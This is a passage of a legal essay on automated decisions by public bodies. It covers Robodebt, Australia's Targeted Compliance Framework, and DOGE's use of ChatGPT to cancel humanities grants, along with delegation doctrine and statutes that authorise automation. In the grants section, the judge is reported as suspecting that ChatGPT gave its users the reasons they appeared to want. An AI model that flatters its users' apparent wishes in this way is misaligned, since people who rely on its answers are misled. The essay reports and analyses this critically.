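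Other people found the fault once the scheme was running. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases from March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court considered the point. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts had little chance of learning about his rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme continued.

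It took a lawsuit to stop the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, and the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little in dispute. Deanna Amato sued next. The department had billed her for about $2,750 and taken her tax refund towards it. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and eight days later it agreed to a Federal Court order in *Amato v Commonwealth* declaring the demand invalid. The order recorded that the information before the decision-maker could not have shown that Amato owed a debt. Because both sides agreed to the order, no judge had to decide a contested case about the scheme's legality.

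By then the scheme had run for more than four years. The government had claimed about $1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about $750 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded that money and paid compensation after a class action. In July 2023, the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had acted dishonestly to conceal that it had no legal basis.

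The commission also considered the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The debts would have been unlawful even if officials had divided by 26 by hand. Automation lowered the cost of the calculation, so more people received a bill.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

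By the time the commission published its report, another Australian welfare system had been unlawfully cancelling payments for over a year. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, was again involved.

Australian job seekers have to meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments in return for their benefits. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has determined the penalties for those who do not. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations makes the policy, and Services Australia pays and withdraws the benefits. A large computer system runs most of the process.

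A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, and two interviews meant to check whether the person can do the tasks, the person enters the "penalty zone". The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The benefit is already below the poverty line ($978 a fortnight for a single adult, according to research the Ombudsman cites), so many people have no savings to live on in the meantime.

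Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 sets two conditions for these penalties. The decision-maker must be satisfied that the person has persistently failed to meet the obligations, and the person must have failed to show a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, if both conditions held, the decision-maker had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" and left the conditions the same, so the decision-maker also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment with an employment adviser but turns up later the same day.

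Nobody changed the computer system when the law changed on 8 April 2022. An official at Services Australia still considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official decided that they did not and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. Before that date, this correctly applied section 42AF(2), because the law left nothing further to decide. From then on the cancellations were unlawful, because the software left no point at which anyone could exercise the new discretion, and officials did not exercise it on their own initiative.

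The department could legally automate, because the act allows the department's head, the secretary, to use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. But a decision that requires discretion still requires it when a program makes the decision. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman's guidance for agencies acknowledges this. That question did not arise here, because neither a person nor a program weighed the circumstances.

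Every case also had a human in the loop, but that person answered only one of the two questions on which the cancellation legally depended.

The cancellations affected 964 people before the department's secretary paused them on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a neighbouring section, where the department did not pause cancellations until September. The Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations under section 42AF(2) were contrary to law. Unlike a court judgment, an ombudsman's opinion is not binding, but the employment department accepted all seven recommendations and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments anyway, because an official could have considered their circumstances and still cancelled, so the department has had to review the decisions one by one.

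### Why the mismatch lasted

The employment department had asked for the change from "must" to "may", and it believed the change would make no practical difference. It told the Ombudsman in February 2025 that the amendments were meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The explanatory memorandum gave this view some support, since it stated that Parliament should not expect changes in process. But it also described a power to withhold a penalty wherever one was not the appropriate response, which is wider than anything the existing process allowed. Whatever the department intended, Parliament enacted the word "may", and the department cannot reverse that.

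Between them, the department's policy and legal teams knew enough that they could have found the contradiction while drafting the bill. The policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the legal team knew this too. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood the new wording and did not explain its consequences for automation. According to the department, the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

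In April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia asked the employment department what removing "must" would do and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. The department then wrote that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. Services Australia raised no further concern, and could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself about the change.

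Once the law was in force, the agencies' checks were unlikely to catch the fault. The employment department tested whether its software followed its business rules, the department's own instructions for how the system should behave. Those rules were out of date, so software that followed them would pass despite the fault. Services Australia had a procedure for finding decisions that legislation did not support, but the people who used it also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

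The system had other faults that were easier to find. Two programming errors kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, and fixing them caused another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Staff could discover these errors by comparing what the software did with what the department intended. The automatic cancellations worked exactly as the department intended, so someone could find the problem only by comparing that intention with the statute.

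In September 2023 outside lawyers warned the department about the cancellations while advising it on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on them. It received a draft in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought that the draft advice gave it enough reason to stop at once. This seems right, because a pause would only have delayed some penalties by a few months if the lawyers had turned out to be mistaken, whereas continuing meant that people lost the money they lived on.

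The 2022 act had also required the department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias in digital employment services. More than three years later, the secretary had not issued one. The department had drafted a framework but postponed the work after the Robodebt commission reported on the dangers of automated welfare decisions, because it wanted its rules to match a planned government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later.

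The consultancy Deloitte, which reviewed the computer system for the department, reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. By then the department had also paused reductions and several other kinds of cancellation. The Ombudsman left three matters for a second report: whether the process leading to cancellation is fair and reasonable, the role of the private employment services that set most people's tasks, and whether the agencies are doing enough for people who lost payments.

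### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In both Australian cases, the agency responsible for the decision made it in the wrong way. In the American case *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the people who used the system had no power to make the decision.

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and similar work. Congress gave the agency's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally hear first from a council that includes 26 private citizens. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI, to the extent the law allowed. The endowment's staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated their connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

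On 12 March 2025 the endowment's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created by executive order to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed a grant before. Fox had already searched the descriptions of the endowment's grants for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results in a spreadsheet under headings including "Craziest Grants".

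Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted each short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He did not use the full applications, which would have explained the projects. Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to produce the lists of grants to cancel.

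Many of ChatGPT's answers were bizarre. It connected DEI with an exhibition about whaling, recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. McMahon, the judge in the case, suspected that it was giving its users the reasons they appeared to want. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any project about history or culture relates at least slightly to diversity. An official who read the answers critically could have rejected the worst of them, but the government could not name any grant that Fox had saved by disagreeing with ChatGPT.

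The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He saw that some made no sense, and on 1 April he emailed Fox asking him to spare those projects, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Over the next two days DOGE sent out the notices from an email address outside the endowment, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The notices cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE had marked 1,057 of these as DEI, and it cancelled the rest because the previous administration had awarded them.

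### Two holdings that are easy to confuse

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on several grounds, including that DOGE had acted ultra vires. That holding did not depend on Fox's use of ChatGPT. She decided who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers in her separate findings on the Constitution.

To decide whether DOGE had acted ultra vires, the judge first looked for a source of power. The endowment's statute mentions only the chairperson and the council. The executive orders that set up DOGE told it to advise agency heads, and they could not have authorized more, because a president cannot grant a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has provided. The government's own argument in another case also counted against it. To keep DOGE's records out of reach of freedom of information requests, it had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory and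 that no statute had created it.

The government replied that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decision. The documents contradicted this account, and McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called his name on the notices a "fig leaf". In 2025, before the government had disclosed most of the evidence, McMahon had found that the grant holders had not yet shown that they were likely to succeed on the same claim.

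McMahon also had to apply the strict test from the nuclear waste case, which requires an agency to have broken a specific prohibition. No law says that DOGE may not cancel humanities grants. She reasoned that the requirement is meant for agencies that misuse a power they have, whereas DOGE had none. An appeal court might find this too generous, particularly because, as she admitted, many of the provisions she relied on concern awarding grants, not ending them. But if the requirement applied to DOGE, a body with no powers would, strangely, be safer from challenge than one with a few, since Congress rarely writes prohibitions for bodies that do not exist yet.

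If McDonald had run the same prompt himself and cancelled the same grants, this part of the ruling would not have applied, but he would still have had to explain his criterion. Congress had told the endowment to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities, so a filter that counted diversity against a project did nearly the opposite of what the statute required.

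The First Amendment forbids the government to withdraw funding from private speech because it dislikes the viewpoint, and the Fifth Amendment restricts distinctions based on race, religion or sex. The government also argued that if anyone had drawn such distinctions, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications as part of an official action, they are the government's own "for constitutional purposes". She compared the government to lawyers who file invented citations and blame the software.

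It is hard to see how a court could have held otherwise, since any agency could then evade the Constitution by having a chatbot discriminate for it. The ruling still leaves harder cases open, because here DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale, along with written reasons that often named the forbidden ground. ChatGPT marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI but not one for veterans in west Texas, and McMahon treated the difference as evidence of a distinction based on race. If the model had produced only a score from 1 to 20, the grant holders would have had much less to show a judge. It mattered little here whether ChatGPT's stated reasons had really produced its answers, because Fox had put those reasons in his spreadsheets and defended several of them under oath.

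The grant holders might never have learned about ChatGPT without a court order. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered more, the government handed over about 3,700 further documents, including the spreadsheets.

Judge McMahon's judgment is from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. An appeals court could overturn the ultra vires holding without deciding that DOGE had the power it used. The government argued that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes and belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. Two emergency Supreme Court orders in 2025 gave that argument some support. McMahon distinguished those orders because the grant holders relied on constitutional and statutory limits on power,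 not on their contracts, and she did not order the government to pay anyone immediately.

### Comparing the faults

| Case | What the system did | Which limit the government crossed | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread yearly income evenly over fortnights and calculated debts from it | Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight | Government lawyers in 2014, a tribunal member in 2017, a law firm in 2018 |
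| Targeted Compliance Framework | Cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without excuse | From April 2022 someone had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate | The teams that drafted the amendment, and Services Australia in 2021 |
| Humanities grants | Labelled grants as DEI from short descriptions | DOGE had no power to decide which grants to end | The acting chairman in April 2025; grant holders only after disclosure |

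The legal faults in these cases match three of the ways a system can leave its mandate. Robodebt used a test that was not in the statute, the compliance system no longer matched the law after it was amended, and DOGE had no authority to pass on to any system. None of the cases involved an AI agent taking a step that nobody had authorised. Two involved no machine learning, including Robodebt, which harmed the most people and relied on simple division.

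Better software would have helped in some of these cases more than others. A programmer could have repaired the compliance system by adding a step in which an official considered the person's circumstances. Robodebt needed evidence that the department did not hold, so any lawful version would have had to bring back much of the slow work with payslips that the scheme was designed to avoid. For the humanities grants, DOGE would have lacked authority even if it had replaced ChatGPT with a perfectly accurate classifier.

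Ordinary software testing would not have exposed the central fault in any of the three cases, because it compares a system with its specification and cannot show that the specification is wrong or that its author had no right to write it. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, and the compliance system did what its business rules required. ChatGPT's answers were often poor, but McMahon held that it made no difference whether a grant was really about DEI.

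Some people noticed the problems early. The lawyers at Social Services gave their advice before Robodebt issued any debts, and McDonald objected before most of the notices went out. Services Australia's question about the word "must" would have been the easiest to act on, because the bill was still a draft and nobody had yet lost a payment under it.

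## When may a public body let a machine decide?

In the case of the Australian compliance system, an act allowed the department's secretary to use computer programs to make decisions. Many public bodies use software under statutes that do not mention it, and lawyers disagree about whether those statutes allow software to make decisions. Some argue that software is a tool, and that an official with the power to decide may use any suitable tool. Others argue that an official who lets software decide has delegated the decision and needs a statute that permits the delegation.

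### The argument that software is a tool

A tax office doesn't need a statute before its staff can use calculators. The officer who types in the figures still assesses the tax, and parliament has already given the officer that power. A spreadsheet that does a thousand sums at once is only faster, and a program that fetches the figures itself only saves typing. It is hard to say at which of these steps the officer would no longer be acting within that power. Requiring new authority would also cast doubt on decades of routine payments calculated by computers, and would benefit no one if the sums were right.

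In *Assessing Automated Administration*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) conclude that United States law contains no intrinsic barrier to government use of AI, even when no human takes part in the individual decision. They begin their defence of automation with the flaws in human decisions. Officials get tired and forget things, and the outcomes of American disability benefit claims vary markedly depending on which official decides them. They also cite research estimating that an algorithm for bail decisions could cut the jailing rate by up to 42% without any increase in crime.

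Better accuracy does not give an agency legal authority, so Coglianese and Lai also answer two constitutional objections. The first rests on the rule that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. They note that courts have applied this rule loosely, and reply that a machine-learning system needs a goal stated with mathematical precision, so its principle would be clearer than most. The second is that American courts are wary of letting private firms exercise public power, which could be a problem when a contractor builds the system. They reply that courts mainly worry that a firm will serve its own interests, whereas an algorithm optimizes for whatever objective its operators set. They add that the government must actively supervise those operators.

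The reply about precision is weaker than it looks. The principle has to come from Congress, but an agency or its programmers usually choose a model's objective. Suppose a statute tells an agency to protect children who are in danger. The agency's records show which families were reported twice, so its programmers train a model to predict second reports. That objective is precise, but it is not the one in the statute. The argument also fits language models badly. For example, Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants contained no mathematical objective.

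Courts worry about accountability as well as self-interest when a public body delegates to outsiders. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not pass certain decisions about telephone networks to state regulators. Although those regulators were public bodies, the court was concerned that delegating to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable.

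### The argument that it is a delegation

When a legislature gives a power to a particular officer, it chooses who will answer for the decision, and it usually assumes that this officer or a colleague will look at the case. An officer who uses a calculator still decides what to add, but a program that receives an application and sends out a refusal leaves the officer nothing to do. A public body may move from one to the other in small steps, but by the end no officer knows that the case exists, so none can explain or reconsider the decision.

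Requiring a statute also places a fairly light burden on a government. The government has to tell the legislature which decisions it wants to automate and defend that choice before the system affects anyone. If the plan is sensible, the legislature should usually approve it.

British tax legislation allowed an authorised officer to determine a penalty for a late return. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal cancelled a penalty because a computer had issued it and the revenue could not show that any officer had determined it. Parliament then passed the Finance Act 2020, which allows the revenue to use a computer for functions that tax law gives to its officers, and treats that rule as always having been in force. The revenue got this authority easily, which supports the delegation view. But because Parliament backdated the rule, the revenue lost little by automating before it sought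 permission.

The two arguments are strongest for different uses. The tool argument is convincing for a step inside a decision that an official goes on to make, such as adding up a claimant's income, but much less so when the program's output takes legal effect by itself. Australian officials draw roughly the same line. The Attorney-General's Department's 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, explains that a department needs no legislation to automate general administration, such as allocating a minister's correspondence. Provisions that authorise automation generally cover powers conferred by legislation.

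### Pintarich and the unread letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a decision can exist if nobody has reached one in their mind. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men and then entered some details into a system that produced letters from templates.

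The letter went out on 8 December in a Deputy Commissioner's name. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by the end of January. Celantano had not read the letter and could not later explain how that sentence got in. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then maintained that it had never waived the interest, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part.

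Pintarich argued that the 2016 decision was ultra vires because the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, released him from the rest of the debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test for a decision as requiring both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter was a manifestation, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

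Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the majority had taken a fair description of how decisions are usually made, from a refugee tribunal case, and turned it into a requirement. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with the wrong text and signed it unread, the office could not have disowned it. He also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", since government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He doubted the majority's view that this kind of unfairness would seldom arise.

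*Pintarich* is narrower than the rule it is often cited for, that a computer cannot make a decision unless a statute allows it. The majority's reasoning does point towards that rule, but a person was handling the request, and neither side argued that the software had decided anything. The requirement that a decision involve a mental process also worked against the citizen in this case, because it let the agency go back on a letter he had relied on.

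Kerr's view of the facts seems better, because the tax office chose its templates and was better placed than Pintarich to check them. Taken alone, his test might let an agency automate anything its officers may do, provided the output looks official. But he also distinguished a valid decision from a "purported" one, which can have practical effects until a court sets it aside. Using that distinction, a court could treat automated output as at least a purported decision, so that people can rely on it or challenge it, and still hold it unlawful if no statute allowed a program to make it. Under the majority's test, an agency with an unauthorised system could try to defeat a challenge by arguing that there was no decision to review.

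### Statutes that let a computer decide

Legislatures can authorise automated decisions in advance, and the Australian Parliament has often done so. Australia's social security legislation has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001, and by 2024 the Attorney-General's Department had counted 46 instances of primary legislation with such provisions, only some of which included safeguards.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, now says in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that "express legislative authority is required" when a system makes an administrative decision under legislation. The note is not a statement of official policy or legal advice, and a court could disagree with it. It will still influence new laws, because departments must have their bills drafted by OPC and must first consult the Attorney-General's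 Department if they need this authority.

The guidance also requires the bill to name, by position, the person who has ultimate responsibility. The usual method is a deeming provision, which treats the computer's decision as if a minister, secretary or chief executive had made it. The secretary has never seen the file, but this fiction is useful because it supplies the decision that was missing in *Pintarich* and preserves any right of appeal against the secretary's decisions. Deeming does not make the program's decision lawful, as the cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework showed.

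Britain has a similar provision for benefits. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or a computer to make a decision, provided an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. It doesn't require anyone to approve each case, and it makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the benefits department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The article suggests that a fully automated process with little human oversight may breach the section, because nobody would really be responsible for the computer. No general British statute gives other public bodies the same permission.

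The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted most of the ban in British data protection law on significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Such decisions were previously allowed only if they were necessary for a contract, the law authorised them or the person explicitly consented. Tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation must now tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention if they ask. Lifting the ban does not give a public body the power to automate a decision. If a housing statute requires an officer to decide, a council still cannot leave the decision to software.

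German law is stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion. The section also excludes cases where the authority has leeway in judging whether a standard is met, as an examiner does when marking an essay. Separate, looser rules for tax and social security allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

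Under Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, whether an authority may automate a decision depends more on the kind of case than on the wording of the power it is using. An authority may automate a case if it has determined beforehand that such cases need no individual consideration. If some points do need it, an official can assess those points and let the system complete the decision. People must write the system's rules in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules from data. A person who is refused must generally be able to ask for a free review by a human.

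The Finnish approach suits mixed caseloads better. Suppose a council "may" renew a resident's parking permit and does so for everyone who still lives at the same address. On its face, the German section excludes full automation because the council has discretion. A Finnish authority could automate the simple renewals and give the rest to staff. But the authority decides which cases count as simple, and a backlog gives it a reason to count more of them.

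### Automating discretion in Australia's disability scheme

In August 2026 Australia's parliament went further than either country and expressly allowed computer programs to make discretionary decisions. The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The agency that runs it processes more than 660,000 claims a day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), and could not do this by hand.

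The new law lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to act under four sections of the scheme's act, most of them about paying claims. The programs may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or be "satisfied" that a requirement is met. The minister can add other sections by legislative instrument, which parliament can scrutinise. If a section involves judgment, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate.

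Before a program can exercise judgment, the chief executive must make a written "standard operating procedure" that lists circumstances in which the answer must always be yes or always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect. For example, the program might approve a walking aid if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. If a case matches none of the listed circumstances, an official decides it. The department argues that people therefore still make the decisions in "truly discretionary" circumstances.

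This is close to the policy that the House of Lords accepted in *British Oxygen*, written as a flow chart. Its weak point is how cases reach an official. The ministry in that case had to hear anyone with something new to say, but the program refers a case only when it matches nothing on the list. Suppose the list includes "claim made after the deadline" as a ground for refusal, and a woman claims late because she was in intensive care. The program refuses her claim, and no one considers her reason unless she complains. Wrongly approving someone harms them much less, so automated refusals need more care than automated approvals.

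In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) proposed that parliament generally forbid automating discretion, except where it clearly benefits the person. To their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised automating discretion before. They also objected that the minister's power to add sections could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated. People with Disability Australia's *Supplementary Paper* (2026) asked parliament to prohibit automated decisions altogether.

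The government made smaller changes in its amendments of 1 July. The chief executive must publish certain automation arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the whole law in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate's amendments of 18 August concerned other matters, such as fraud and debt recovery, and the bill passed with no further changes to its automation provisions.

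The law includes two safeguards, but both are limited. First, the chief executive can replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", but cannot delegate this power. Brennan and colleagues pointed out that staff who notice a mistake will be unable to substitute a better decision, and that the chief executive doesn't have to consider a request to do so. With hundreds of thousands of claims a day, the chief executive can personally correct very few. Second, people keep their ordinary rights of review, but only for decisions that carry them.

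The chief executive must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The Targeted Compliance Framework lacked this kind of safeguard. But a failure to take those steps does not affect the validity of the program's decisions. The department argues that doubt about thousands of daily decisions could disrupt people's support, and notes that judicial review remains available. A claimant can still win by showing that a decision broke the law, but not merely by proving that nobody had checked the program against the act.

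### Proposals for general rules

Australia has added provisions for automated decisions one statute at a time. The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. In 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported, but it had not legislated by September.

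On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a fast right of review, and have humans oversee high-risk decisions, with the power to override them, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the bill would also set up the monitoring body the commission recommended. Bills from independents seldom become law in Australia without government support, so its main effect may be to put pressure on the government over its own plan.

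A general statute would most help people subject to the older provisions, which often permit automation without requiring safeguards. But it could also make automation too easy. If one section let every agency use computers for any decision, parliament would lose the main advantage of requiring a statute, which is the chance to consider whether a particular power is suitable for automation. It would probably be better to set common safeguards for all agencies but authorise automation separately for each power.

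New Zealand and England are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 New Zealand's justice minister asked its Law Commission (2026) to review the legal issues. The commission observed that agencies identify legal risks separately, which can lead to bad practice in some places and needless caution in others. The Law Commission for England and Wales has included public sector automated decisions in its latest programme of law reform. It noted that public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and that judicial review is "not well-suited" to examining automated decisions, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer. Neither project has yet produced a law.

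### When an official only signs

A public body generally does not need a statute to use software that only makes recommendations. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing takes this view of the disability scheme, and it follows from the tool argument. It also lets agencies easily avoid the delegation argument by having an official approve whatever the system produces. Whether a public body needs permission to automate may then depend on whether that approval counts as a decision.

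In 1970 an English court considered a case in which one minister had let another decide for him. A company called Lavender had applied to dig gravel on farmland, and the housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though it was formally the housing minister's. The same reasoning should apply when a public body lets a model decide, especially since a model, unlike a minister, is not accountable to Parliament.

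The majority's test in *Pintarich* leads to a similar result for a different reason. An official who signs a document without considering the case has given an outward sign of a decision, but has not gone through the mental process the test requires. On Kerr's approach, the signed document would count as a decision, or at least a purported one, and a court could set it aside because the official had ignored what the statute required. That result is more useful to the person affected, who wants a court to examine the refusal.

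Courts have been more lenient when an official claims to have used their own judgment. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consult a risk score in sentencing because the score was not the "determinative factor", as Coglianese and Lai note. This rule is reasonable but hard to check, because even an honest judge may not know how much the score affected the sentence.

Under European data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how the output was used in practice. The European Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when deciding whom to refuse. The British act of 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

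When a person carries out an assessment, it can be hard to see how little that person decides. In November 2025 Australia made a classification tool mandatory for aged care. Assessors visited older people and recorded their needs, but the tool determined the level of funding and the assessors could not override it. iTnews reported that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time the Senate passed a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgment, not replace it. The lower house had not yet passed the bill. By September the government had introduced its own fix, which Chaney criticised for covering only results that were "clearly incorrect".

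The disability agency planned something similar for its new support assessments. Staff would interview each person, and a tool would generate the plan. Staff could not amend the plan, but could ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said this was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has "real power over the outcome". They are right, because the assessors would supply the tool with data but would not decide the outcome.

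Officials need the power to disagree with the system, and the time and information to use that power. An official who must review 400 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than 70 seconds for each. More time would not help much if the screen shows a score and no documents. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, because the recommendations may be good. An agency could learn more by having officials decide a sample of cases before they see the system's answers, and comparing the results.

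None of this matters much when the law leaves no room for discretion. An official who approves a correctly calculated pension can rely on the software as they would on a competent colleague. Human approval, however careful, also cannot give an agency a power it lacks, so it would not have made Robodebt lawful.

New York's legislature tried to define meaningful human review in its LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024. As signed, the act required such review when state agencies used automated systems for public benefits or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limitations, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the act and put more weight on disclosure, including an inventory of the state's AI systems.

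## How precisely must the law say what a system may do?

A legislature that permits automation must still decide how precisely to describe what it permits. Lawyers have long experience of vague descriptions in company law, because for more than a century an English company, like a public body, could act ultra vires.

### Ultra vires in company law

A Victorian company had to list its objects, the kinds of business it existed to carry on, in its founding document. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects were to make and sell railway carriages and other railway equipment, and to trade as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to build it. The company backed out, and Riche sued. In 1875 the House of Lords held that building a railway was outside the company's objects. The contract was therefore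 void, and even a unanimous vote of the shareholders could not have made it valid.

According to *From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986), the usual justification for limited powers was that they protected investors and creditors. Someone who bought shares in a carriage maker could expect it not to spend the money on a Belgian railway. But the rule could also deprive an outsider like Riche of a contract he had made in good faith.

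Company lawyers responded by drafting longer lists. The rubber company in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) had some thirty objects clauses, followed by an instruction to treat each one as independent of the rest. The Lords disliked this way of drafting but held that the company had the power to underwrite shares in an oil company. In 1966 the Court of Appeal accepted a clause that allowed any business the directors thought they could usefully add to the existing one. Parliament later removed most of what was left of the doctrine. Under the Companies Act 2006 a company's objects are unlimited unless its constitution restricts them, and a restriction generally does not invalidate a contract with an outsider.

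A mandate limits what a body may do only if it is narrow enough to exceed. Companies escaped this limit by writing their own objects clauses broadly. A public body cannot rewrite its enabling statute, but it usually writes the instructions for its own software, and it has the same reason to make them broad. Losing the limit also matters less in company law, because shareholders who dislike a new line of business can sell their shares, whereas people who depend on a benefit cannot take their claim to another government.

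Broad public powers are also hard to exceed, but courts in Europe can rule that the breadth itself is unlawful. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as a democratic society needs. The first condition requires more than a statute, because people must also be able to find the law and foresee, at least roughly, how officials will use it.

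### SyRI and its seventeen kinds of data

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for fraud in benefits and taxes and for breaches of labour law. Several agencies pooled their files, software compared the files with a risk model, and analysts checked the results. The ministry then issued a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. Officials had been linking files for years before the legislature gave SyRI its own statutory basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they compared water consumption with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

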